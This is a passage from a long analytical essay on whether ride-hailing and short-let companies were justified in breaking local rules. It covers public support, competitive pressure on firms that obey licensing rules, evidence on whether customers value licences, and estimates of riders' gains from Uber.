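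Airbnb's record in New York shows how long people can take to notice less obvious harm. Residents came to blame short-term lets for higher rents and noisy strangers, and Kang treats the city's eventual strict enforcement as a case of the public learning from experience. But New York State had banned most of those lets in 2010, and Airbnb was still suing the city over its limits in 2023. Tenants and neighbours were harmed in the meantime.

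### Two limits on the argument

Kang's argument applies only where an elected government decides whether to enforce the rule. A mayor may back down because Uber's passengers vote. A taxi firm or an injured customer doesn't need those votes, and if the law gives them a private right of action (a right to sue without waiting for a regulator), the company's popularity helps it little in court. Kang notes that taxi companies sued Uber and Lyft where they could, although American courts largely dismissed the claims. Barcelona's taxi drivers had more success with the suit that led Europe's highest court to class Uber as a transport service.

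Napster's opponents were private companies too, so Pollman and Barry's advice to fight in politics largely matches Kang's condition. A private suit doesn't always shut a business down. The makers of video recorders beat the film studios in the Supreme Court in 1984, though they won on the law and not because people liked recording television.

The limit is less firm than it looks, because voters and legislators decide whether private parties can sue, and a popular company can sometimes persuade them to rule out lawsuits that its popularity would not help it win. San Francisco's voters, for example, rejected Proposition F, which would have given neighbours a right to sue. According to Barry and Pollman, Airbnb and its allies bought more than 120 minutes of television advertising during the campaign for every minute bought by the other side.

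Shareholders are also potential plaintiffs, and they need not care what voters think. In Delaware, where roughly half of America's publicly traded companies are incorporated, directors who knowingly break the law for profit breach their duty to shareholders, who can sue them. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) documents how Nevada and the Cayman Islands have made such suits very hard to bring. Elon Musk's companies X and Neuralink have moved their incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. Even in Delaware, a plausible claim that the law doesn't apply presumably helps directors who say they meant to obey it.

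Kang also does not defend rule-breakers in general or argue against regulation in general. Regulatory entrepreneurs may fail to win public support, or may lose it later, as Uber did when problems with safety and discrimination came to light and governments regulated it more aggressively. The companies he defends face real uncertainty about how an old rule applies to a new kind of business. His best example fits this description poorly, because Miami-Dade's one-hour rule covered hired cars in general. Its application to Uber was uncertain only if one accepted Uber's claim to be a broker and not a car service.

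### Whose voices officials hear

Barry and Pollman see a benefit in mobilising users, because an app makes it almost effortless for passengers to object to a cap that normally only taxi owners would organise over. But the app helps only its users to object, and the people the service harms may have nothing in common except the harm. Barry and Pollman give the example of a town that relaxes its limits on water pollution with its voters' support, while the people downstream have no vote there.

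Kang can answer that New Yorkers eventually turned against Airbnb. He also says that Uber and Lyft generally accepted passenger safety rules and resisted only barriers to entry. But Barry and Pollman report that Uber often pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted, and it left Austin over fingerprinting. Public anger about a taxi cap can therefore also help a company get rid of a safety rule.

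Campaigns can also mislead the people they recruit. The legal scholar Abbey Stemler calls such campaigns "platform advocacy" and argues that platforms exploit users' irrational behaviour as well as openly asking for their support. During the 2015 fight over a cap in New York, Uber's app told anyone who tried its "De Blasio" feature to expect a 25-minute wait, regardless of actual conditions. That same year, according to *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, Uber gave regulators in St. Louis eight boxes of supposed user petitions that held only bottled water.

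The companies' campaign in Austin cost $8.6 million, compared with a previous city record of $1.2 million. *Disrupting Democracy* (Claypool, 2016), a critical report for the consumer group Public Citizen, adds that a local news report rated claims in the campaign's television advertisements "mostly false". Claypool also explains that Uber could credibly threaten to leave a city because it owned no cars there, whereas a taxi firm that left would lose its fleet and its medallions.

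Kang concedes that critics could call such campaigns deceptive, and says he is not presenting them as a model of participatory democracy. He replies that people seem to judge these businesses sensibly from their own experience. Austin's voters support his view, since they rejected the companies despite the spending. But experience is less useful for judging a proposed law than for judging a ride. A passenger knows whether the car came on time, but has to rely on what others say the law would do.

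Secrecy is more awkward for Kang's argument, which depends on officials and voters seeing what companies are doing. He mentions in a footnote that Uber built a system called Grayball, which identified government officials and hid its cars from them in the app. A company that hides from inspectors is avoiding the public decision that is supposed to justify its lawbreaking.

A service may also be popular because its price is unsustainably low. Uber cut fares by 25 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference. Figures that emerged in 2015 showed operating losses of $470 million on revenue of $410 million. Residents who wrote to save their cheap rides were partly defending a discount that investors paid for and could withdraw once the rule was gone. Kang describes the subsidies as a way to win customers but doesn't consider whether they distort the public's verdict.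 Part of Uber's appeal, such as paying by phone, didn't depend on subsidies, so public support is still some evidence in its favour.

Even a company that wins may leave the old rule in place for everyone else. Many American states require carmakers to sell through independent dealers, but Tesla wanted to sell directly to drivers. New Jersey eventually passed a law that lets Tesla run up to four outlets. The law covers only makers of zero-emission cars that held a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla, and other carmakers still had to use dealers.

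## The case that competition rewards the provider who skips the licence

New Jersey exempted Tesla from selling through dealers, but other carmakers still had to use them. Taxi firms made a similar complaint about Uber and Lyft, which had often started without any exemption. In *Whither Uber?* (2015), Edelman, then an associate professor at Harvard Business School, argues that when officials don't enforce a rule, competition puts the firms that obey it at a disadvantage, because customers see the lower price but not what a company skipped to offer it.

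Edelman imagines a company called Acme Widgets, which makes cheaper widgets by dumping its toxic waste in a river. Its competitors pay to control their pollution, as the law requires. Customers don't know about the dumping, so they buy from Acme and its market share surges. Few people would celebrate that, because the public has to pay for the clean-up. Edelman thinks there are reasonable arguments that Uber and Lyft did much the same with insurance, inspections and background checks.

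### Better technology and skipped costs

The comparison works only if we can tell why a company's price is low. The company may have found a cheaper way to provide the same ride, or it may have stopped paying for something the law requires, leaving other people to bear the cost.

Edelman gives the apps a good deal of credit for cheaper methods. Under the old system, a customer phoned a dispatcher, who radioed the drivers. Addresses got garbled, the dispatcher often didn't know which car was nearest, and some dispatchers allegedly wanted kickbacks for airport trips. A driver might abandon a booking for a passenger who hailed him, and the person who had booked might take another cab, each half expecting the other not to show up. An app saves money without shifting costs onto third parties. It sends the location as text, shows the passenger the approaching car, penalises both sides for not turning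 up, and replaces an expensive taximeter with an ordinary phone.

Taxi and limousine drivers typically had to give fingerprints, which tie a criminal record to the person applying. Uber and Lyft skipped this step and used commercial services that searched by name, so a driver with a bad record could submit a friend's details. Uber also looked back only seven years. Edelman notes that, in California's lawsuit against Uber, 25 drivers had passed the company's checks but would have failed the fuller ones the law allowed. They were a small share of Uber's workforce, but they show that the difference in screening affected who could drive.

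His sharpest criticism concerns insurance. The companies encouraged drivers to rely on personal policies, which cost less than commercial ones. Historically, they refused to cover a driver who hit someone while he had the app running but no booking, saying that he was not yet working for them. If he told his own insurer what he was doing, it would refuse the claim too and probably cancel his policy. He could go without cover or lie. If he lied, the insurer paid, and premiums rose for drivers who had never used the app. California closed part of this gap in July 2015 by requiring the companies to provide liability cover while drivers waited for bookings.

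Some savings come from both efficiency and avoiding regulation. A driver who uses his own car doesn't need a second vehicle or an unpaid trip to the taxi depot, but he also avoids commercial inspections and insurance. Nobody can tell from the fare alone how much of the discount came from each.

Edelman allows that competition may eventually correct some of this. If a company gives its own passengers less safety than it promised, they may find out and leave. He sees no reason to expect competition to correct harm to third parties, and thinks only enforcement can.

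### An invented example with two firms

Suppose two firms each carry 500 passengers a day in the same city. They have the same app and the same kind of cars, and each spends $9 a ride on drivers' pay, fuel and software. Both hold a licence, which adds $2 a ride for insurance, inspections and fingerprint checks. Each charges $12 and makes $1 a ride, or $500 a day. Passengers see only the price and the waiting time.

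One firm drops the licence and cuts its price to $10, still making $1 a ride. Suppose 200 of the other firm's passengers switch to save $2. Drivers go where the passengers are, so the wait for a licensed car grows from five minutes to eight, and another 100 passengers leave. The unlicensed firm now carries 800 people a day and the licensed firm 200. The licensed firm can respond in three ways:

| Licensed firm's response | Its price | Its rides a day | Its daily profit | Rival's daily profit |
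|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the licence and the old price | $12 | 200 | $200 | $800 |
| Keep the licence and match the rival's price | $10 | 500 | –$500 | $500 |
| Drop the licence and match the rival's price | $10 | 500 | $500 | $500 |

Copying the rival is the most profitable choice, even if the managers would rather obey the law. Both firms then earn what they did at the start, and neither can go back to being licensed on its own without losing most of its passengers. An expected penalty of more than $2 a ride would make keeping the licence more profitable.

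Passengers together save $2,000 a day. Whether the city is better off depends on how much harm the licence requirements prevented. If the insurance and checks had prevented $3 of harm to other people on each ride, the city loses $3,000 a day to save $2,000. If they had prevented only 50 cents, it comes out $1,500 ahead. Market shares move by the same amount in both cases. They would also have moved that way if the first firm had saved its $2 through better software, at least until its rival bought the same software. We therefore can't tell from a provider's growth whether it found an efficiency or took a shortcut.

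The example leaves out passengers who would pay extra for a licensed ride. If there were enough of them, and they could tell which cars were licensed, the licensed firm could survive charging $12.

### Firms that obeyed, and firms that copied

Edelman's real-world example of a firm that followed the rules is Hailo, a British app for booking licensed taxis. It arrived in New York in 2013 with strong investor backing and left North America in October 2014. Edelman blames the permanent cost advantage Uber got from casual drivers. Silicon Republic's *Hailo pulls out of North America because of too much competition* (2014) partly supports this, reporting that Hailo cost more because it dealt only with established taxi drivers.

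Hailo is a weaker case than Edelman makes it, because the company had other troubles. Griffith (2014), in *Why a taxi app with $100 million in funding failed*, explains that it signed up only a tiny fraction of New York's 40,000 yellow taxi drivers. Many didn't carry a smartphone for work and could find passengers easily enough without one. The city's payment processors used outdated technology that was hard to connect to the app, and the company blamed an "astronomical marketing spend". By 2015, Uber's cars in New York also fell under the city's licensing system, so skipped licences may explain little of the price difference there.

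The firms that copied their rivals fit his argument better. GrabTaxi, a Southeast Asian app, offered only lawful commercial vehicles until Uber entered its markets. GrabTaxi then started GrabCar, which used casual drivers whose legality was in dispute. Uber had earlier been in the same position, with licensed cars, when Lyft began offering rides with ordinary drivers. Kalanick complained in a 2013 policy paper that regulators' inaction had produced "one-sided competition". Edelman says Uber could have helped regulators to act, or sued its rivals, and did neither. That is a little unfair, since Uber had at first lobbied California's commission to shut those rivals down. It copied them when enforcement didn't come, much as the licensed firm does in the example.

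Austin allows a comparison because its law changed. After Uber and Lyft left in May 2016 over the city's fingerprinting rule, six smaller companies agreed to follow it, and within weeks startups had taken on thousands of drivers, according to Fortune (2016). A year later a state law overrode the city's rule. Uber and Lyft returned on the day the governor signed it, and their new drivers no longer needed fingerprint checks. Xconomy's *Uber, Lyft Return to Austin With Tech Edge, But Upstarts Grew Roots* (2017) reported that RideAustin, a local nonprofit, and Fasten, another company, planned to keep fingerprinting new drivers.

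RideAustin's weekly rides fell from 59,000 to 22,000 after Uber and Lyft returned to Austin, according to The Texas Tribune (2017), although some RideAustin customers were students leaving for the summer. Fare, one of the city's three leading services before the return, closed about a week after it, telling customers in an email that it couldn't endure the loss of business (CultureMap Austin, 2017). RideAustin cut its fares to match Uber's and Lyft's, citing "extreme price sensitivity" in a statement (Community Impact, 2017).

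These events don't measure the cost of obeying a rule, because Uber and Lyft were operating lawfully by then and a fingerprint check is a one-off cost that a driver spreads over many rides. BuzzFeed News' *Uber And Lyft Are Back In Austin* reported that the two companies had returned charging less than the local firms. Uber at least could afford to. The Conversation put its funding from banks and investors at $11.5 billion and its 2016 loss at nearly $3 billion. That kind of subsidy makes it harder to tell whether a company's prices are also low because it is more efficient or because it skips rules. Still, the stricter check didn't keep most of RideAustin's customers once a cheaper ride was available.

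### Emissions tests in New York State

Private garages in New York State provide better evidence. The state licenses them to test cars' exhaust emissions, and a car that fails needs repairs. A garage that passes a car that should fail spares the owner those repairs and may win other repair work worth thousands of dollars a year, while the exhaust harms the people who breathe it.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and the researchers think differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain this. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, raised the pass rate further, but by less than the one before. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages responded to competition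 with more leniency than established ones, leading what the researchers call a "race to the bottom".

The parallel with ride-hailing isn't exact. Car owners plainly want a pass, whereas many passengers may never think about a driver's insurance. Prices for the tests were restricted, so a new garage couldn't attract customers with a discount, and the researchers limit their finding about new entrants to markets with such restrictions. All these garages also held licences, and a licence does little good if nobody checks how its holder behaves.

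The mathematical model in Branco and Villas-Boas's *Competitive vices* supports the same conclusion. In the model, obeying the rules raises a firm's cost on each sale but lowers its chance of being caught breaking them, and more competition leads firms to invest less in obeying.

By contrast, a study summarised on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) found that competition effectively deters corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. The two findings could both be true, because Bennett and colleagues describe markets where customers benefit from the violation and the government can't monitor it well. Skipped insurance fits that description, since the passenger gets a cheaper ride and nobody notices until a crash.

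### Whether it selects for companies that ignore the law

Edelman also thinks this kind of competition affects which companies win. Few firms can fight regulators in scores of places at once, and those that do need employees who are comfortable ignoring official orders. He doubts that a company can teach its staff which laws to ignore and which to follow. He lists Uber's scandals up to 2015, including a threat to dig up dirt on critical reporters, a "God view" that let staff watch any passenger's trips, and an analysis of overnight journeys meant to count one-night stands.

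Ignoring one law may make a company respect others less. Competition may also favour founders who already had little respect for the law, while more cautious ones stick to licensed limousines and lose. Kalanick's past fits the second explanation, because he had previously run Scour, a file-sharing service that went bankrupt after the film and record industries sued it. Yet Uber didn't use unlicensed drivers until Lyft had done so.

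Edelman's worry looked stronger in March 2017, when the New York Times revealed Greyball, the system that hid Uber's cars from officials. Within days Uber's security chief banned staff from using it against local regulators, according to Fortune (2017). That year Edelman argued in Harvard Business Review that regulators should shut Uber down. Jagannathan (2017) discusses his argument in a column written after Kalanick resigned as chief executive under pressure from investors.

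The technology analyst Ben Thompson rejected the link between Uber's conduct towards regulators and its conduct inside the office. In Stratechery's *The Uber Conflation*, he defended the company's fight with taxi regulators but treated an engineer's allegation that Uber had tolerated sexual harassment as a separate and inexcusable matter. He thought Kalanick's mistake was failing to enforce limits on conduct unrelated to that fight. But he granted that the nature of Uber's business had made living above the law acceptable inside the company. He thereby concedes much of Edelman's point, though he thinks a better chief executive could have prevented the damage.

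Edelman's evidence for the claim is thin. His list of scandals concerns Uber alone, although Lyft had skipped the same licences first. *When Your Competitors Ignore the Law* adds other companies, including Zenefits, which used uncertified staff to sell insurance and helped some of them get round state training requirements. Edelman chose these companies because they broke rules, and he doesn't compare them with similar firms that obeyed. The claim may also hold only for a time. Bennett and colleagues note that in Branco and Villas-Boas's theory, new entrants break more rules at first and comply more once they are established. Uber's ban on using Greyball against officials fits that pattern, although it came only after the press had exposed the system.

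### The reply that many of the rules were wasteful

Anyone who agrees with Kalanick about taxi regulation will say that Acme's river is the wrong comparison, because a river needs protecting and many licensing rules protected only taxi firms. On this view, the $2 in the two-firm example bought nothing, and everyone gained when one firm stopped paying it. Thompson adds that if tracking and ratings can keep passengers safe, the officials who shield taxi firms are the ones violating the spirit of the law.

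Edelman concedes some of this. He doesn't count missing medallions as a shortcut, since in most places the law treats an app ride as booked ahead. He calls this "a clever hack". He also accepts that it's reasonable to ask whether the standard requirements for commercial drivers improve safety, though he thinks frequent inspections are bound to help. In *Efficiencies and Regulatory Shortcuts*, Edelman and Geradin also present both the view that some requirements are outdated or protectionist and the view that they protect the public. They look for rules that would let platforms keep their efficiencies without harming people who aren't customers.

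Edelman objects to each company deciding for itself which rules are wasteful. He wants officials to enforce the existing rules against everyone and to change the bad ones formally. He cites Napster as evidence that enforcement wouldn't kill the technology. He argues that no lawful service could compete while Napster gave music away. After a court shut it down, iTunes and Spotify found legal ways to offer much the same convenience.

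He also thinks companies can get rules changed without breaking them. Uber could have asked a town with terrible taxis for a temporary waiver. When Southwest Airlines was planning cheap flights in 1967, a federal board kept fares high and would have shut the airline down for defying it. Southwest flew only within Texas, where the board had no authority, and was ready to expand when federal regulation ended. In 2015 AT&T wanted to offer wifi calling with a newer text service for deaf users instead of the one federal rules required. It asked the regulator for approval and got it within days.

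The AT&T case can support either side. Sprint and T-Mobile had already launched wifi calling without meeting the requirement, and AT&T complained that the rules bound it but not them. But Kang could fairly cite the case for his own side, because the regulator might have moved more slowly if nobody had broken the rule.

Equal enforcement also needs officials willing to enforce. Pennsylvania's regulators had imposed a $49 million penalty on Uber, but Edelman saw "scant evidence" that others would follow. He admitted that a possible future penalty is little help to a taxi firm that is losing customers now.

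## Whether customers notice or value a licence

The example of the two firms left out passengers who would pay extra for a licensed car. Both Koopman and colleagues and Edelman would expect few such passengers, but they disagree about whether customers lose anything by ignoring the licence.

### A licence badge on a home-repairs site

The most direct test of whether customers value a licence comes from an American website where people hire painters, plumbers and other home-improvement workers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studies more than a million requests posted there over about eight months. A customer describes the job, and a limited number of professionals pay a fee to send in quotes. Each quote appears with the price, the professional's average rating out of five, the number of reviews and, for some professionals, a badge showing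 that the site has verified their licence.

People who get licences probably differ in other ways from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would not show the badge's effect. The researchers instead compared bids that the same licensed professionals made before and after their badges appeared. The site displayed a badge only after checking the professional's uploaded proof of a licence, typically about six days later. The wait varied, and the site's staff said that its length had nothing to do with who the professional was. If customers valued licences, a larger share of the later bids should have won work.

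The researchers found no statistically significant change in the chance of being hired. About 7 percent of bids led to a recorded hire, and this test alone could not rule out a modest effect of one percentage point, a seventh of that rate. But the same method could detect something customers cared about. It showed that a professional's first review raised the chance of being hired by 2.8 points, and by 10 points in a smaller sample that tracked more closely when customers made up their minds.

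They then estimated the effects of price, ratings, reviews and the badge together. A high quote may reflect a better worker, which hides how much customers dislike paying, so the researchers used the distance between the professional and the customer to isolate the effect of price. A longer drive raises the professional's costs but shouldn't make the work more attractive. They handled ratings similarly, using how generously each professional's past reviewers had rated other people.

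In most versions the badge's effect on hiring was close to zero. The largest estimate, 1.5 percentage points against a hiring rate of 7 percent, was only marginally significant. In that version, customers responded so strongly to price that the researchers valued the badge at about $3 off a $200 job, or 0.06 of a star. A professional whose licence cost more than that per job could not have recovered the full cost from these customers.

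Customers did value the badge more when some bidders had it and others didn't, which is when it can help them choose. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues also report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If so, a licence would matter most where no bidder has reviews. The working paper's evidence on this was weak. In one test, the badge seemed to help professionals who hadn't yet been hired through the site, but in another it had no extra effect for those without ratings.

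A missing badge also didn't mean a professional was unlicensed. In public profiles collected from the site in 2018, 10 percent of professionals mentioned a licence in their own text but only 6 percent had a verified one. Some jobs, such as general contracting work in California for $500 or less, needed no licence. The study therefore measures how much customers value an extra mark of approval, not how they would react to a plain warning that a bidder was breaking the law.

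### What customers knew when they hired

The researchers also surveyed people across the United States who had paid for home improvements in the past year, whether or not they had used a website, and kept 5,219 reliable responses. They asked each person for up to three reasons for choosing their professional. Half the respondents mentioned price, and another 14 percent mentioned cost. Quality, reviews and recommendations each came up in 13 or 14 percent of responses. Fewer than 40 people, under 1 percent, mentioned a licence.

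Many of these customers didn't know about a licence in time to use it in choosing whom to hire. While 61 percent said they knew that the person they hired was licensed, just over half of those learned it only when they signed the contract, which leaves about three in ten customers who knew earlier. A third of those who knew had taken the professional's word for it, and only 6 percent had found out from a government website. When asked, 37 percent were unsure whether the law required a licence for the job.

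Yet 53 percent favoured licensing rules and only 16 percent opposed them. The researchers suggest that customers may trust the rules and their enforcement to keep quality acceptable. Customers who do have little reason to check a licence themselves.

### Strict states and lax ones

Customers who ignore licences could still benefit from them if the requirements kept bad workers out of the trade. To test this, Farronato and colleagues compared places with different rules for the same occupation, combining fees, exams, minimum ages and required experience into a single strictness score. Painting contractors in Massachusetts, who only had to pay $250, scored one standard deviation below the average. Plumbers in Rhode Island, who scored one standard deviation above it, had to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience.

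Customers received about 2 percent fewer quotes where licensing rules were one standard deviation stricter. They also paid about 3 percent more, and over a fifth more for jobs likely to cost over $1,000. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the site again. Nor did they post more requests, as they might have done if strict rules reassured them. These are correlations, since no state changed its rules for the study, but the results were nearly identical after adjusting for the details customers gave about each job.

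The site's data can't show whether any of these trades would do as well without a licence. The researchers left out states with no licensing rules for an occupation, so they compared stricter licences with looser ones. Everyone in the data also worked through a site that published reviews and verified licences, and in 2018 about 17 percent of the professionals had passed its background check. A customer who hires someone from a card in a shop window has none of this information.

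Reviews are also a poor record of safety risks. According to the study, a customer might not realise a roofer had ignored basic safety measures until it was too late to leave a review. Rating inflation makes reviews even less informative. The study's data may also be too small to detect very rare but costly mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how reviews can miss rare but serious harm. Suppose one electrical job in 10,000 causes a fire under lax rules, and strict rules cut that to one in 20,000. Farronato and colleagues used reviews and repeat business from 122,530 completed hires. If all of those had been electrical jobs, strict rules would have prevented about six fires, and six bad reviews among so many would barely change the averages. If each fire did $400,000 of damage, strict rules would save $20 a job, while the 3 percent rise in price costs about $8 on the average job on the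 site. If each fire did $50,000 of damage, strict rules would save only $2.50 a job and customers would be better off with lax rules, but the site's ratings would look the same.

Studies that measure quality more directly mostly support the critics of licensing. Farronato and colleagues cite research on electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and doctors in which tougher requirements either made no difference to quality or made it worse. They found few exceptions. The main one was teaching, where tougher requirements helped mainly in high-income areas.

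### Licensed and unlicensed drivers on one app

Athey and colleagues used phone data to compare driving in Chicago, so their results don't depend on what passengers notice. They found that UberX drivers drove about as well as licensed taxi drivers. But taxis and UberX differ in other ways too, such as who owns the car and how Uber monitors the driver. A cleaner test of licensing would compare licensed and unlicensed drivers offering the same service.

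To drive for Uber in New York City, a person must take a defensive driving course, a 24-hour course for hired drivers and a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and pass a fingerprint check. The whole process costs at least $2,000. New Jersey requires no occupational licence for Uber drivers. Drivers from both places can pick up passengers in New Jersey, and the app generally sends whoever is closest, so which kind of driver a passenger gets is largely a matter of chance.

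*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) used this overlap and also studied Houston, where drivers needed a city licence until a state law overrode the rule in May 2017. It found no consistent evidence that licensing improved ratings or driving. Houston drivers who joined after the change did as well as those who already held licences, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

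In an early draft of their paper, Hall and colleagues reported only small differences between licensed and unlicensed drivers in New Jersey. Licensed drivers' ratings were about 0.05 of a star lower, and their share of hard braking was about 0.4 percentage points below the roughly 7 percent for unlicensed drivers. The draft also covered Seattle and Tacoma, where new drivers had to take a four-hour online safety course. Hall and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, concluded that licensing reduced the number of drivers and raised base fares but had little influence on satisfaction or safety.

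*Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, Jason Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation, analysed ride-hailing trips in New Jersey and Houston. According to a 2026 review by CLEAR, the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, licensed drivers in New Jersey got lower ratings but braked hard less often, while those in Houston got higher ratings and braked hard more often. This reversal probably has more to do with who the drivers were than with licensing, although the two places' licences differed and could have had different effects. CLEAR rated the causal evidence as low because Hicks had adjusted for few of the drivers' characteristics.

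This is a better test than reviews, and it supports the same conclusion. It covers the parts of a licence that teach people to drive, but it is little evidence about the fingerprint check, which is meant to keep out people with records of violence or fraud. Such people may still drive well. Uber had also screened the unlicensed drivers itself and continued to monitor them. *Service Quality on Online Platforms* reports a randomised experiment in which drivers, especially the worst ones, improved after receiving information about their past driving. The studies therefore compare a licence plus Uber's controls with Uber's controls alone.

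Passengers have little chance to turn unlicensed drivers away, because the app picks the driver. They choose only between companies, and a company's compliance seems to matter little to them. Didi, for instance, is by far China's largest ride-hailing company, although it ranks low in official figures on the share of rides with a licensed driver and car.

### Registration numbers on short lets

Short lets seem to allow a better test of customers' choices, because guests pick a particular home and some cities require hosts to display a registration number. San Francisco made this requirement effective in September 2017, when it agreed with Airbnb that hosts must register and post the number on their listing pages. Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2025), in *How do short-term rental regulations affect market outcomes?*, compared listings in the city with listings in nearby cities and found that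 nights booked fell by 22 to 31 percent and prices rose by about 3 percent.

In January 2018 Airbnb removed almost 5,000 unregistered listings, nearly half of its listings in the city. Guests could no longer book those homes, whatever they thought of the rule, so the change doesn't show that they were avoiding homes without a registration number. They may have paid higher prices because they valued registration, or because there were fewer homes left to book.

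A better test would compare registered and unregistered homes in the city during the four months before the removals, when guests could still book either. Bibler and colleagues didn't make that comparison. No published study seems to isolate how guests respond to a displayed registration number, so claims that they do or don't care about one are guesses.

*The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) found that in the two years after Chicago introduced registration and a new tax, its active Airbnb listings fell by 16.4 percent relative to three other cities. The fall was significant only once the platforms had begun sending the city detailed data. This suggests that hosts left because officials could now find them, not because guests were avoiding them.

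Guests might struggle to act on a registration number even if they wanted to. Airbnb tells guests on its help page about "pending" and "exempt" registration numbers that a missing number doesn't mean a host is breaking the rules, because not every city requires one, and that homes marked as pending or exempt are fine to book. Both statements may well be accurate, but a traveller who doesn't know the local law can't treat a missing number as a warning.

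### Two opposite conclusions from the same finding

Farronato and colleagues offer two explanations for why customers paid so little attention to the badge. Licences may tell customers little that matters to them, or customers may assume that everyone who bids complies with the law. They could not tell which explanation was right, and the two lead to opposite policies.

If the first explanation is right, customers lose nothing by ignoring the licence. They look at reviews because reviews describe the work, and stricter rules make customers pay more for the same result. Koopman and colleagues could also fairly cite the New Jersey and Houston results as support, since the licensed drivers there had spent time and money on requirements that made no consistent difference to the ride.

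On the second explanation, customers ignore the licence because they think the state has dealt with it. If officials stopped enforcing the rule, customers would go on choosing by price and ratings, and unqualified workers would win jobs with low bids until something went wrong. The data from the home-repairs site can't rule this out, because they come from states where licensing laws were in force and may have kept the worst workers away.

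Which explanation fits probably depends on the trade. Florida lets people without a licence design interiors as long as they don't call themselves interior designers. A client who dislikes the room can see what is wrong with it and say so in a review, but can't see whether an electrician has left a loose connection behind the wall. The first explanation seems right for interior design, where the licence does little for anyone. For electrical work, we lack evidence on fires and insurance claims, and star ratings and repeat business can't supply it.

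Neither explanation supports the claim that competition rejects unlicensed providers. Customers on the site preferred people with good reviews and low prices, and someone could have both without a licence. Competition therefore seems able to drive out providers whose faults customers can see, licensed or not, but it puts little pressure on unlicensed providers whose faults are hidden.

Customers may still want licensing to be required. A majority in the survey supported it, though almost nobody gave it as a reason for hiring anyone. Austin's voters likewise kept fingerprint checks, yet RideAustin lost most of its rides once Uber and Lyft came back with lower fares and no such checks. The voters and the riders may have been different people, but one person could sensibly vote for the checks and still take the cheaper ride. The vote applies to every driver in the city, including those who drive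 the voter's family, while paying more for a fingerprinted driver protects the rider for a single trip.

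## What customers gained and what others lost

Passengers also give little weight to harm to people outside the car when they choose a ride. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, whose study of road deaths is discussed below, noticed the same omission in the 2014 poll of economists that the Mercatus paper cited. Many of the economists wrote that competition would help consumers, but none suggested that it might harm anyone else, and one Nobel laureate wrote that he saw no such effects.

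Some harms come from providers skipping licensing requirements, and others from the number of providers. An unlicensed provider can fairly be blamed for skipping a fingerprint check or an insurance policy that would prevent or pay for some harms. But licensed cars also fill up the roads, and licensed short lets also take flats away from tenants. Only a limit on numbers, or a charge, does much about that, and a government can require a licence without setting a limit. In 2013, California made ride-hailing companies hold permits but did not limit the number of cars.

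### Riders' gains from UberX

Economists measure a customer's gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most the customer would have paid and the price. Someone who would have paid $20 for a $13 ride gains $7. Companies rarely know what customers would have paid, but Uber has unusually good data. Its surge pricing raises fares when cars are scarce, and its app records everyone who looks at a fare and declines it.

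*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) examines nearly 50 million occasions in early 2015 when someone looked for an UberX ride in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco. Fares rise when people most want a ride, so simply comparing bookings at high and low fares wouldn't show how riders respond to price. The paper instead uses the way Uber rounded its price multiplier, which turned 1.249 into 1.2 times the normal fare and 1.251 into 1.3 times. Riders on either side of that cutoff faced nearly the same conditions but saw different prices, so the drop in bookings there shows their response to price. The paper also adjusts for waiting times, which change at the same cutoffs.

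Repeating this at each step gave them a demand curve. If 70 percent of people book at the normal fare and 63 percent would book at a fare 10 percent higher, those 63 percent each gain at least a tenth of the fare when they pay the normal price. Adding up these gains across the steps gives the total surplus. The researchers assumed that nobody would pay more than 4.9 times the normal fare, which keeps the total down.

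Riders were not very sensitive to price. A fare 10 percent higher typically cut bookings by about 5 percent. Cohen and colleagues estimated that UberX riders in the four cities gained $2.88 billion in 2015. That was $1.57 for each dollar spent at normal fares, and more than six times what Uber kept. Extrapolating to the whole country, they put the gain at $6.8 billion. Two of the five researchers worked for Uber. Another, the Chicago economist Steven Levitt, told UChicago News that the debate had focused on people whom Uber hurt, mainly medallion owners, and that "There's little discussion of the benefit to consumers."

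The design gives convincing evidence of what people do in the minutes after they open the app, when they have few alternatives. If Uber disappeared for good, they would find other ways to travel and lose less than the estimate. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that riders might lose more than the estimate if all ride-hailing were banned, because Lyft would go too.

Other estimates are much lower. For *The Demand for Mobility*, Christensen, Nino and Osman (2023) gave randomly chosen Uber riders in Egypt large discounts for three months. Halving the fare more than quadrupled their use of Uber, so demand was far more sensitive to price over months than over minutes. An early version of the study estimated an elasticity of about −8, meaning that a 1 percent rise in fares cuts rides by about 8 percent.

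*Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) estimates that American riders outside New York and Seattle gained $3.5 billion in 2019. It applies the Egyptian elasticity of 8 (ignoring the minus sign) to the United States. If the elasticity is the same at every price, riders' surplus equals their spending divided by one less than the elasticity, so an elasticity of 8 gives a seventh of spending, or 14 cents on the dollar. Americans may not respond to fares as Egyptians do, and an elasticity of 4 would give 33 cents.

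Estimates of riders' gains in New York depend heavily on how good the alternatives were. Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, modelled riders who could also take a taxi or public transport. They found a gain of 72 cents per dollar spent on Uber and Lyft, and larger gains where and when other transport was poor. Shapiro (2018), in *Density of demand and the benefit of Uber*, found that Uber's advantage was smaller where demand was denser. Anderson and Davis report Shapiro's figures as about 2 percent of fares in central Manhattan and 10 percent in the less dense outer boroughs.

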